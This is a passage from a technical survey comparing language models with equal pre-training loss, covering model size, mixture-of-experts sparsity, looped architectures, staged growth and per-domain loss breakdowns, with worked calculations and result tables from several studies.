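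Opposite effects on different tasks can cancel in an average, so both groups looked at each task separately. Neither saw models of different sizes separate on any task. But they judged by eye whether the points overlapped, which is a weak test, and some tasks have too few questions for a better one. TriviaQA has 11,313 questions, so at 40% accuracy the sampling error of a score is about half a point. CLUEWSC, the Chinese pronoun task, has 508, and at 70% accuracy the error is two points. A two-point effect of model size would be hard to see on CLUEWSC even in a perfect experiment.

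A more direct test would fit, for each task, a curve of the form

score = f(loss) + c · ln N,

where N is the number of parameters, and report c with a confidence interval. If c were 0.8, for instance, a model with 20 times as many parameters would score about 2.4 points higher at the same loss. An interval that excluded anything above 0.1 would be much better evidence for a single curve than any correlation between loss and score.

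There is also no mathematical reason for the curves to coincide, because a model's probability for a correct answer depends on its loss on that answer, not on its average loss. Du and colleagues make this point themselves and present the common curve as an empirical finding. They limit the claim to a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, for example, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks.

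### Equal loss, different transfer

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), by Liu, Xie and colleagues, is an older paper and the best-known counterexample. They studied masked language models, which predict a hidden token in a sentence from the words on both sides. They trained these models on artificial text from known sources so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss.

Liu and colleagues trained models of various sizes on each of three data sources until their losses were close to the minimum, and so almost equal. The first source was a random grammar, with a minimum loss of 3.196 nats. The second was a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step, with a minimum of 3.758. The third was text sampled from Meta's OPT language models, restricted to a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, with a minimum of 1.865.

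The main test of what the models had learned was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's representations (the vectors of internal activations it computes for an input) while the model stays fixed. For the artificial grammar, the probe had to identify a grammatical category in the structure behind the sentence. Larger models did better than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, by 6.9% on the grammar, 4.5% on the hidden Markov model and 2.0% on the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

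A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, so the probe has more to work with, and this could explain some of its advantage. Two further comparisons avoid the problem, at least in part. In one, Liu and colleagues trained a model of the same size with an additional objective, designed to make its representations less useful without raising its loss. In the other, they replaced the representations by a lookup table containing the true probability of every token:

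| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that degrades the representations | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss and the worst probe accuracy. A model can therefore predict perfectly without a representation from which a linear classifier can easily recover sentence structure. The ordinary model has such a representation because of how it was trained, not because its predictions are better.

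Liu and colleagues connect these differences to the flatness of the loss surface, which is the loss considered as a function of the model's parameters. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. If one starts at a minimum and changes every parameter independently by a small random amount with variance s², the loss rises on average by about

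(s²/2) · trace.

A smaller trace means a flatter minimum, where small changes to the parameters do less damage to the predictions.

Training can favour flat minima because even a model with the lowest possible loss makes errors on individual tokens, so each training step still changes its parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that with stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method, these changes slowly move the parameters along the set of minima towards flatter ones, where the trace is smaller. The proof assumes that the learning rate is very small and that the minima form a smooth, connected surface. The experiments used a different optimizer, AdamW, but the trace still fell after the loss had converged.

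Model size matters because a large model can reproduce a small one, for instance by duplicating its parameters, so the large model's flattest minimum is at least as flat as the small model's. Liu and colleagues used such duplication to compare traces across sizes. On the grammar data, among models with more than 9 million parameters, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. At a fixed size, the degraded model had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the ordinary model.

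These are correlations, and flatness may not be what makes the representations useful. But Liu and colleagues prove a connection in one small case, where a one-layer model has to restore a missing bracket in a balanced string. The model can do this by counting opening and closing brackets with two neurons, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both solutions have the minimum loss, but the counting solution is the flattest, and it also works on strings whose brackets don't balance.

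It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary language models. Du and colleagues object that the theory covers only models close to the minimum loss, while large language models are far from it. The examples support this objection, since the ordinary model in the table above is 0.008 nats above the minimum, while the tied models of 600, 300 and 100 million parameters in the earlier example are 1.60 nats above theirs. At 1.60 nats, the models could differ in their predictions as well as their representations, and Liu and colleagues' theory doesn't predict which would be better.

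The tests also differ. Du and colleagues prompted their models and scored the output. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the representations or fine-tuned the whole model, continuing its training on the new task. Two models with almost identical predictions will give almost identical answers to prompts that resemble their training text, but one may still be the better starting point for fine-tuning. So the two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues also cite some evidence of differences under prompting, from earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in the prompt despite having similar perplexity.

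### Knowledge and code at equal compute

Experiments on dividing a fixed compute budget between model size and training text give a more practical reason to expect differences. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At each budget, a larger model must be trained on less text. Loss plotted against model size is therefore U-shaped, and the bottom of the U is the best size for that budget.

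Roberts and colleagues asked whether the best model size is the same for every skill. They measured the loss on correct answers in 19 datasets, nine for factual knowledge and ten for code. They removed the reading passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about given texts, so that the model had to answer from memory. They formed their hypotheses on about half of the datasets and checked them on the rest.

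Every knowledge dataset favoured larger models than the overall loss did, and every code dataset favoured smaller models trained on more text. They call knowledge "capacity-hungry" and code "data-hungry". They predicted the best sizes for the overall loss using the scaling law Meta had published for its Llama 3 models, which had different training data, so this reference point is somewhat uncertain. That doesn't affect the comparison between knowledge and code, which used the same models.

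One possible explanation is the training data. The standard mixture was 58% fact-rich documents and only 20% code, so code may have favoured more text because each model saw so little code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at the smallest budget by varying the share of code from about 11% to over 80% and the share of knowledge from 22% to 85%. A larger share of relevant text raised the best model size for a skill. But at equal shares, knowledge still favoured larger models than code did, and its best size rose faster as the share grew.

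Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A model can use one rule of syntax in millions of programs, but it has to store most facts separately. Benchmarks with many programming languages also seemed to favour larger models than Python-only benchmarks did, perhaps because small models can't compress the rarer languages well. They treat this as a hypothesis because they had not planned the comparison.

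The choice of validation set has a similar effect. Roberts and colleagues used validation samples from two collections of web pages, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and from The Stack, a collection of code. As they changed the ratio of code to knowledge in the training data, losses on the web pages followed the knowledge benchmarks and losses on The Stack followed the code benchmarks, so none of the three represented both skills.

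At the smallest budget, the best model size differed by more than 30% between validation sets with the standard training mixture, and by almost 50% with some other mixtures. The difference shrank as budgets grew but was still over 10% at the three largest. A developer who validates on web pages will therefore build a larger model than one who validates on code.

### From equal compute to equal loss

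Roberts and colleagues compared models with equal compute, not equal loss, but their U-shaped curves also make a prediction about tied models. Fix a compute budget and let x be the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. Near the best size x*, the validation loss is approximately a parabola:

L(x) = L* + b(x − x*)².

Two models at x* − h and x* + h have the same validation loss. One is too small for the budget and the other is too large. Now suppose that the loss on some skill follows a parabola with its own curvature a, and that its best size is shifted by d:

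S(x) = S* + a(x − x* − d)².

The smaller model's loss on the skill minus the larger model's is

a(h + d)² − a(h − d)² = 4adh.

The curvature b of the validation loss no longer appears. The larger model is better at a capacity-hungry skill, for which d is positive, and the smaller model is better at a data-hungry skill, for which d is negative. The models tie only if the same model size is best for both the skill and the validation loss. Otherwise, the gap between them grows in proportion to h.

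The earlier example provides a pair to try this on. The models with 300 million and 100 million parameters took about the same compute and tied at a loss of 2.95. By Qin and colleagues' scaling law, the best size for that budget is about 173 million parameters, so each model is a factor of about 1.7 away and h is 0.55. The validation loss has a curvature of about 0.1 there. If the skill has the same curvature and its best size is 30% larger, then d is 0.26, and

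4 × 0.1 × 0.26 × 0.55 = 0.057 nats.

If the smaller model assigns a probability of 40% to a one-token answer, the larger model would then assign it about 42%. These figures are illustrative. The 30% is the difference Roberts and colleagues found between validation sets at a slightly smaller budget, and individual skills may have other curvatures.

Most tied models did not take equal compute to train, so it is useful to have a version without that condition. In the scaling law, the loss above the minimum consists of a size term and a data term. Suppose that the loss on a skill depends on the same two terms but with different weights:

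skill loss = constant + p · (size term) + q · (data term).

If two models have the same overall loss, the larger one's size term is lower by some amount Δ and its data term is higher by the same amount. Its loss on the skill is therefore lower by (p − q)Δ, so overall loss determines loss on the skill only if p equals q.

With p = 1.1 and q = 0.9, the best model size for the skill at fixed compute is 32% larger than the best size for the overall loss, close to the shift used above. The models with 600 million and 100 million parameters from the earlier example, whose size terms differ by 0.45 nats, would then differ by 0.09 nats on the skill. That difference would raise a probability of 40% to almost 44%.

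A larger model can't be better at everything than a smaller model with the same loss, because its better predictions on some tokens of the validation set must be offset by worse predictions on others. It can still score higher on every benchmark if the benchmarks happen to test the things it is better at.

### Rare skills

Skills that are rare in the validation set hardly contribute to the loss, so this balancing barely limits them. Huang and colleagues expect only larger models to learn these skills.

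Huang and colleagues start from a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and each feature has a strength, the amount by which learning it reduces the error on that task. A network of width N has room for N features. They prove that the best network of that width keeps the N features with the greatest frequency times strength, where frequency is how often the feature's task appears in training.

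Take a common task that makes up 95% of the training examples and a rare one that makes up 5%. Let the features of each task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, with the jth feature having strength 1/j². The best networks add features in this order:

| Width | Feature added | Frequency × strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.2375 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.1056 |
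| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.0594 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.038 |

A network of width four learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data, although it could represent the task's strongest feature in place of a common one. The network learns its first feature of the rare task at width five and its second at width ten.

If the features continue forever, the change from four to five reduces the overall error by 17%, from 0.293 to 0.243. It reduces the error on the rare task by 61%, from 1.645 to 0.645, and leaves the error on the common task at 0.221.

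This doesn't yet show that networks with equal loss differ. If every network learned its features one at a time in the order of the table, a network of width five that had learned only four features would have an error of 0.293 and the same four features as the finished network of width four. Loss would then be enough to tell which features a network had learned. Huang and colleagues expect training to follow roughly this order.

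Now suppose the wider network learns the rare feature earlier. It has learned the first three common features and the rare one, but only 16% of the fourth common feature. Its overall error again equals that of the network of width four, at 0.293. Its error on the rare task is much lower, at 0.645 against 1.645, and its error on the common task is higher, at 0.274 against 0.221. Whether real models with equal loss differ like this depends on whether larger models learn rare tasks earlier, relative to common ones, than smaller models do.

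Huang and colleagues propose a mechanism that could have this effect. A small network never finishes learning the common task, so examples of that task keep changing its parameters strongly. The network learns a little from each example of the rare task, but the next few hundred common examples overwrite what it learned. A larger network has already learned most of the common task, so common examples change its parameters only weakly. What it learns from one rare example survives until the next, and the gains accumulate.

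They derive a condition for when a network keeps a rare feature. The product of the feature's frequency and strength must be at least as large as that of the weakest feature the network would keep if it learned only the common task. In the example, the rare feature's product is 0.05. At width four the threshold is 0.0594, so the network doesn't keep the rare feature. At width five the threshold falls to 0.038, and the network keeps it.

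To test the part about forgetting, Huang and colleagues trained simplified networks on 32 tasks and withheld a rare one for long stretches. After each gap, they presented all the missed examples in a single batch. Although the total number of examples stayed the same, longer gaps made the task harder to learn at every width, and much more so for narrow networks. With a gap of 1,280 steps, small networks briefly learned the task after each batch and then lost it.

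They also trained real language models, using the open OLMo design, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the ordinary training text. Each task used 100 random words to stand for the numbers from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model was given two of these words and had to predict a third word that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition task, it had to predict the word for the last two digits of their sum. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about a thousand per training batch to one every ten batches.

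Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies in the training data than smaller ones did. They also solved word pairs that the researchers had kept out of training, so they had learned the hidden order of the numbers and not just memorized examples. Spacing the examples of the comparison task further apart, without changing their total number, increased the loss on that task.

Huang and colleagues then measured gradients, the directions in which each training batch pushes the parameters. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they calculated the similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that improves performance on the task, where 0 means that the two are independent. The similarity averaged almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model, varying by about 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09, so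 ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons that the task needed.

However, these experiments did not compare models with equal loss. All sizes trained on the same text, so the larger models should also have had lower losses. The same outcome would be expected if loss alone determined a model's skills. The experiments support the mechanism, but they leave open whether a smaller model trained until its loss matched a larger model's would still be unable to do the rare task. Huang and colleagues say they did not test language models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, as the smaller of two models with equal loss usually is.

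### How far the results can be reconciled

These experiments conflict most clearly on TriviaQA, which three of them used. Du et al. and Qin et al. found that models of all sizes followed one curve. Roberts et al. found that the same questions favour larger models, which implies that at equal loss the larger model should do better.

A rough calculation suggests that the conflict is mostly a matter of measurement precision. When Qin and colleagues' scaling law is extrapolated to Du and colleagues' models with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the size terms for the two models differ by 0.30 nats. If the best model size for trivia is 30% larger than the best size for overall loss, the larger model's loss on the answers should be about 0.06 nats lower when the two models have equal overall loss. If the best size for trivia is only 10% larger, as it may be at large budgets, the difference is about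 0.02 nats. Where the smaller model gives a one-token answer a probability of 40%, the larger one would give it between 41% and 42.5%.

A difference of one to two and a half points could easily disappear in a plot where scores range over tens of points, and a correlation of −0.994 doesn't rule it out. The exact figures mean little because they are extrapolated to models up to 50 times larger, with a different corpus and tokenizer. But if the effect is about this size, the two results don't contradict each other. On common skills, loss predicts most of the score, and model size adds a small correction that these experiments were not precise enough to measure.

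Averaging benchmark scores makes the correction even harder to find. At equal loss, the larger model is expected to be slightly ahead on knowledge and the smaller one slightly ahead on code, so the two advantages can cancel in an average that weights both subjects equally. Someone comparing the models should therefore look at knowledge and code separately. A gap of ten points instead of two on a common benchmark is more likely to come from differences in training data or test setup than from size.

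For rare skills there is no comparable estimate. The benchmarks that Du and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used test things that occur throughout ordinary text, or closely resemble it, so their common curves can't be assumed to hold for a language or a procedure that appears once in a hundred million tokens. Repeating Huang and colleagues' experiment with finished models of different size and equal validation loss would test whether the larger ones still learn the inserted tasks at lower frequencies. The inserted examples would have to be frequent enough for the smaller model to see plenty of them, but too few to affect the validation loss. The comparison is complicated by the smaller model needing more text to reach the same loss, which means it sees more examples of the rare task at equal frequency. If it still failed to learn the task, lack of exposure could not be the reason.

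## Models of different architecture at equal loss

The models compared so far were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token, so larger ones also do more computation per token. Mixture-of-experts models instead add parameters with little extra computation, and looped models add computation without extra parameters. Researchers can compare these models with dense ones at equal loss to try to tell which skills depend on the number of parameters and which on the amount of computation. Very roughly, factual knowledge seems to depend on parameters and reasoning on computation, but the main experiments disagree about both, and neither parameter count nor computation explains all the differences.

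### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router computes a score s for every expert from the token's activation vector, keeps the k highest scores, and converts them into weights that add up to one:

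weight of expert i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summing over the k chosen experts.

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not used for this token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the computation per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones that token passes through. Memory use depends on the total parameters, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router picks it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's sparsity as 1 − k/E, where each layer has E experts and the router picks k of them for each token.

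*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a large production model of this kind from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its router picks 8 of 160 experts, for a sparsity of 95%. The model has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The active share is 9% rather than 5% because some parts, such as attention, process every token. Zhipu trained the model on 23 trillion tokens, which is 65 per total parameter but 719 per active parameter, so "tokens per parameter" is ambiguous for sparse models unless one specifies which parameters are counted.

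### Looped models

A looped model that applies a block of 8 layers three times, written 8×3, has as many parameters as an 8-layer model but does as much computation as a 24-layer model.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much the repetition reduces the loss. Their models have a few ordinary layers at each end and a looped block in the middle. They replaced the parameter count N in the usual scaling law by

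N_once + r^φ · N_rec,

where N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those in the looped block, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, a second pass would be worth as much as a second block with its own parameters. If φ were 0, it would be worth nothing. A fit to 116 training runs gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes thus make the block count for about 1.9 times its parameters.

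According to this fit, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes reaches the same loss as a plain model with 580 million parameters trained on the same amount of text. But training it takes as much compute as training a plain model with one billion parameters. At equal loss, the looped model therefore has fewer parameters than the plain one and does more computation per token, whereas a sparse model usually has more parameters than a dense one and does less computation per token.

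### Sparse models that know more facts

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024), the best-known comparison of sparse and dense models at equal loss, began with two artificial tasks. In the first, models had to memorize a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The researchers trained models on books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book from which each model could recall over 90% of the numbers exactly. The size of that book depended on total parameters, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

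In the second task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in graphs of 50 points. They trained on a million graphs and were tested on new ones. Adding experts helped little. Accuracy rose with the number of active parameters, which in these models depended only on width, the length of the activation vectors.

Jelassi and colleagues prove a related result for single-layer models. Suppose a model has to decide whether any point in a graph is connected to both a source and a destination. One part of the input lists the source's neighbours and another lists the destination's. Attention has to combine the two lists at the last position, but the vector it outputs there can hold only as much information as its width allows. Comparing two arbitrary lists takes roughly one bit per point in the graph, so the width has to grow almost in proportion to the number of points. Adding experts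 doesn't remove this requirement, because they come after attention and can't recover information missing from its output.

A dense layer whose width equals the number of points is enough. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, so a dense layer of width 800 has about as many parameters as 64 experts of width 100. If the total number of parameters is fixed, adding experts eventually makes the model too narrow for the problem.

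Memorization has no such bottleneck because the router can divide the examples among the experts. To store a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels with activation vectors of length 100, a model with 100 experts needs about 10,000 parameters in each expert and 10,000 in the router. Each example uses the router and one expert, so only about 20,000 parameters are active, whereas a dense model needs about a million. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

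Jelassi and colleagues then trained ordinary language models on 63 billion tokens from a corpus of about 65 billion, using one data mixture for general language and another for mathematics. When sparse and dense models had the same total number of parameters, the sparse ones did about as well on questions of fact but worse on common sense and mathematics. When they had the same validation perplexity, the sparse ones did better on facts and about as well on the other two.

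The difference in factual recall is consistent with total parameters determining how much a model can store. However, the language mixture included the benchmarks' own training questions and Wikipedia, where most of the tested facts appear. The experiment therefore tests recall of material the models had seen in a convenient form, and the advantage could be smaller for models trained on ordinary web text.

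### Sparse models that get worse at mathematics

Nakamura and colleagues varied sparsity more systematically. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on 125 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, scientific and reference text, and a little code. Adding experts lowered both training and validation loss. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores rose as loss fell, and models with different sparsity but equal training loss scored about the same.

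Results differed on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. As the researchers added experts, the loss on correct answers fell and then rose, even though the training loss kept falling. Accuracy similarly rose and then fell. Among models with equal training loss, those with more active parameters did better. The number of active experts hardly mattered when the researchers adjusted the experts' size to keep the number of active parameters constant.

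Mathematics results were best at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this corpus. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept improving as models grew beyond that size. This resembles the pattern in dense models, where knowledge tasks benefit more from added parameters and code benefits more from added data.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on active computation as well as on tokens per parameter, but the two are hard to separate when the amount of text is fixed. If two models have equal loss, the one with fewer active parameters must have more parameters in total, and therefore fewer tokens per parameter. Comparing models with the same total removes that difference, but then the model with more active parameters usually has a lower loss. Pairs with equal loss and well over 20 tokens per parameter would be more informative. In such a pair,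 the model with fewer active parameters is closer to the best ratio, so if it still did worse on reasoning, its ratio could not be the cause.

Further training and extra computation at test time both raised scores, but models past the best size still did worse than somewhat smaller ones. The researchers trained the models on GSM8K problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Separately, they had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer.

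Models trained mostly on Python code showed a similar pattern on two programming benchmarks, but their training went through the same Python text four times. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, so repetition may explain part of the decline on code. Nakamura and colleagues also caution that the best model for reasoning might be sparser with more training text.

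Zhipu similarly found, when designing its production model, that using 96 attention heads, about two and a half times the usual number for the model's width, did not improve training loss but consistently improved scores on MMLU and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. If head size stays the same, more heads also mean more active parameters and more computation per token, so this finding agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' result. But *GLM-4.5* reports it in one sentence and gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it exceeded the variation between seeds.

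### Looped models that reason better

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) compared looped and plain models on 19 tasks after training them on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The tasks included closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory, and open-book questions, which come with a passage containing the answer. They also included math word problems and "reasoning primitives", such as finding the value of c after "a=3, b=8, c=a".

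Saunshi and colleagues compared the models using isoplots, fitting a straight line to checkpoints from late in each run. At equal loss, looped and plain models did about equally well on closed-book questions, although the comparison required extending some of the lines beyond the data. Looped models did better on open-book questions and word problems, and much better on reasoning primitives.

These are unfinished checkpoints, so the learning rate could have distorted the comparison. But two pairs of finished models in their results happen to tie almost exactly:

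| Model | Distinct layers | Layers applied | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| Looped 8×3 | 8 | 24 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| Plain | 8 | 8 | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| Looped 4×6 | 4 | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The losses differ by 0.004 nats in the first pair and 0.005 in the second, about as much as one might expect between runs with different random seeds. The looped models score 20 and 24 points higher on primitives and about four points higher on open-book questions. The 1.7-point gap on word problems in the first pair means little, because two looped models with 12 distinct layers each, in different arrangements, were six points apart on the same problems, and the one with the higher loss did better.

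Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, ran similar experiments on another corpus and got weaker results. A plain 8-layer model with a loss of 2.47 scored 19.8% on reasoning primitives, while a looped 4×8 model with a loss of 2.50 scored 17.0%. Among their larger models, a 12-layer model with a loss of 2.01 scored 35.4% on primitives. Applying its layers twice raised that score to 41.2%, despite a higher loss of 2.07, but lowered the score on word problems from 5.4% to 3.3%. Looping therefore does not reliably give a 20-point advantage on primitives, and it can raise or lower scores on word problems.

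A looped model that does better at equal loss isn't necessarily the better choice at equal compute, because a plain model of the same depth usually has a lower loss. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared a looped model with a 3.9-billion-parameter dense model that needed as much computation per token. The dense model was ahead or level on every benchmark, with gaps of one to nine points, mostly on knowledge and common sense. In *CHASE* (2026), looped models had worse perplexity than deeper plain models but were competitive on average, and sometimes did better, depending on the architecture and task.

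### What a model can express and what it learns

A plain 24-layer model can do everything that a model of the same width with 8 layers looped three times can, if it has the same weights in layers 1, 9 and 17, in layers 2, 10 and 18, and so on. Yet Saunshi and colleagues' plain 24-layer model scored 47.5% on reasoning primitives, less than all of their looped models with the same effective depth, even though it had more parameters and a lower loss. Training did not lead it to the looped models' solutions, although it could have expressed them.

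Saunshi and colleagues tested this by training a 24-layer model with an added term in its objective that rewarded similarity between the weights of successive blocks without requiring them to be identical. With four-layer blocks and a strong reward, perplexity was 7.38, against 7.40 for ordinary training, but the score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on word problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on primitives. The score on closed-book questions rose by only 1.3 points. A weaker reward lowered the score on primitives to 42.5%, below that of ordinary training, so the effect depends on the strength of the reward.

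In an earlier paper, *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, an overlapping team (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result without changing the training objective. They trained a shallow model, duplicated a block of layers in the middle, and repeated both steps until the model reached full depth. At 2 billion parameters, the finished model had a validation loss of 1.929, against 1.926 for a model trained the ordinary way on the same text. It scored 38.2% on word problems, against 27.1% for the ordinary model, while their scores on closed-book questions were close, at 15.7% and 15.2%. The gain on word problems was still 8 points at 8 billion parameters. Kapl and colleagues found the same with a variant of the method at 1.7 billion parameters. Both models had a loss of 1.96, but the one grown in stages scored 48.0% on primitives, compared with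 34.6% for the other.

In these comparisons, the models with equal loss have the same architecture, number of parameters and computation per token. The model grown in stages also took less computation to train, so extra computation can't explain why it reasons better. Saunshi and colleagues suspect that repeated layers make training favor procedures that apply the same step many times, but they call the cause an open question.

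The decline on GSM8K probably also comes from how the model learns. A model with more experts can at least roughly imitate a smaller one by rarely using the extra experts, although the training objective penalizes uneven use. So the extra experts should not make good solutions impossible. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the decline to spreading the training text over more experts, which leaves each expert with too little text to learn to reason. They also found that changing the learning rate or the initialization, with the architecture fixed, could produce much the same gap between memory and reasoning.

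Jelassi and colleagues prove that a layer that is too narrow cannot express a solution to their graph problem, however much it is trained. But the proof covers a single layer, and the language models they tested had 20, so we can't tell from it whether width limited those models or whether they learned different things.

### Where the experiments disagree

At equal loss, the comparisons come out as follows:

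| Comparison | More parameters | More computation per token | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues: sparse and dense | Sparse | Dense | Sparse better | About equal |
| Nakamura and colleagues: more and less sparse | More sparse | Less sparse | About equal | Less sparse better |
| Saunshi and colleagues: looped and plain | Plain | Looped | About equal | Looped better |
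| Saunshi and colleagues: grown in stages and ordinary | Same | Same | About equal | Grown in stages better |

The disagreement about reasoning is partly about how to classify benchmarks. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as reasoning and Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorization, but both groups found that performance on it depended mostly on loss.

The results for mathematics conflict, possibly because the studies matched their models on different text. Jelassi and colleagues trained separate models on mathematical text, including many worked problems, and matched their perplexity on that text. Nakamura and colleagues matched models on a mixture that was only about a quarter mathematics. Models matched on such a mixture can differ more on mathematics than models matched on mathematical text.

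The two groups also covered different ranges of training tokens per parameter. By a rough count, Jelassi and colleagues' largest sparse model had three or four billion parameters and was trained on 15 to 23 tokens per parameter, and all their other models were trained on more than 25. Few if any of these models were in the range where Nakamura and colleagues saw performance on mathematics get worse.

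The disagreement about facts is harder to explain, since Jelassi and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues both tested TriviaQA. Jelassi and colleagues' training text included benchmark questions, which may have increased the sparse models' advantage. Nakamura and colleagues mostly compared sparse models with each other and matched them on training loss, so they may have missed a small difference, which can also be hard to see in plots for dense models.

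Looped models add to the puzzle. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trained small models on artificial facts and found that looped and plain models both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping didn't add storage. Yet in the table of tied pairs, the 4×6 model scored 0.4 points higher on closed-book questions than the plain 8-layer model, which has twice as many layers to store facts in. If storage capacity determined these scores, the 4×6 model should have scored lower. Both models scored below 10%, so perhaps neither was close to its storage limit, and what they remembered depended more on how well they learned than on their capacity. One could test this by training dense, sparse and looped models on the same text, matching their validation loss, and increasing the number of facts until the smallest model reaches its limit.

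## Breaking the average loss into parts

Two models with the same average loss may differ on facts, code or reasoning in ways too small or too rare to show in the average. Researchers can look for such differences by sorting the tokens of a validation set into groups and comparing the models' loss on each group. The result depends on how they choose the groups, because each grouping averages over differences that another would show.

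### How a large difference disappears

If group g contains a share w_g of the tokens, and a model's average loss on those tokens is L_g, then

log-loss = Σ w_g · L_g.

Suppose a skill governs 0.1% of the tokens, and a model's loss on them falls from 3 nats to 1 as it learns the skill. The probability it typically gives to the right token rises from 5% to 37%, but the overall loss falls by only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats.

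Two runs of the same recipe can easily differ by more than that. In the least noisy of the seed experiments described earlier, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0033 nats, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0047. A skill that lowers the loss by two nats on the tokens it governs would have to govern about 0.5% of all tokens to lower the average loss by twice that figure. With a standard deviation of 0.011 nats between seeds, it would have to govern about 1.6%.

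The same improvement is easy to detect within the group, though it is hard to identify which tokens belong to it. A validation set of a million tokens contains 1,000 that depend on the skill. If the gap between the two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the sampling error of the average gap over 1,000 independent tokens is only about 0.06 nats.

If two models have the same average loss but one is 2 nats better on 0.1% of the tokens, it only has to be about 0.002 nats worse on average on the rest, so nobody could find the skill behind that gain by looking for what the model predicts worse.

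### Sorting by domain

The easiest way to sort text is by its source. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) collected 546 domains of English text and code, including individual discussion forums, programming languages and academic fields. They aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain. They trained six one-billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different public corpus.

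Three of the corpora contained only web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and the models trained on them did extremely badly in a few domains. One had a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of scientific papers that included a lot of LaTeX code. Another had a perplexity of 21,652 on Max, a programming language for music. The other three corpora also included curated sources, and the models trained on them improved much more steadily.

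Even the worst of these failures would hardly affect an overall average. A perplexity of 391,171 is a loss of 12.9 nats. On a second collection of academic papers, the same model had a perplexity of 14, or 2.6 nats. If all 546 domains were the same size, raising one domain's loss from 2.6 to 12.9 nats would increase the average by only 0.019 nats.

Magnusson and colleagues therefore also averaged the perplexities within each source, weighting every domain equally. This makes failures visible, but it can let a single domain determine the result. Six domains with a perplexity of 14 and one with a perplexity of 391,171 have an average perplexity of about 56,000. Averaging their losses and then taking the exponential gives about 60. Anyone comparing two models by domain should look at the separate losses before choosing an average.

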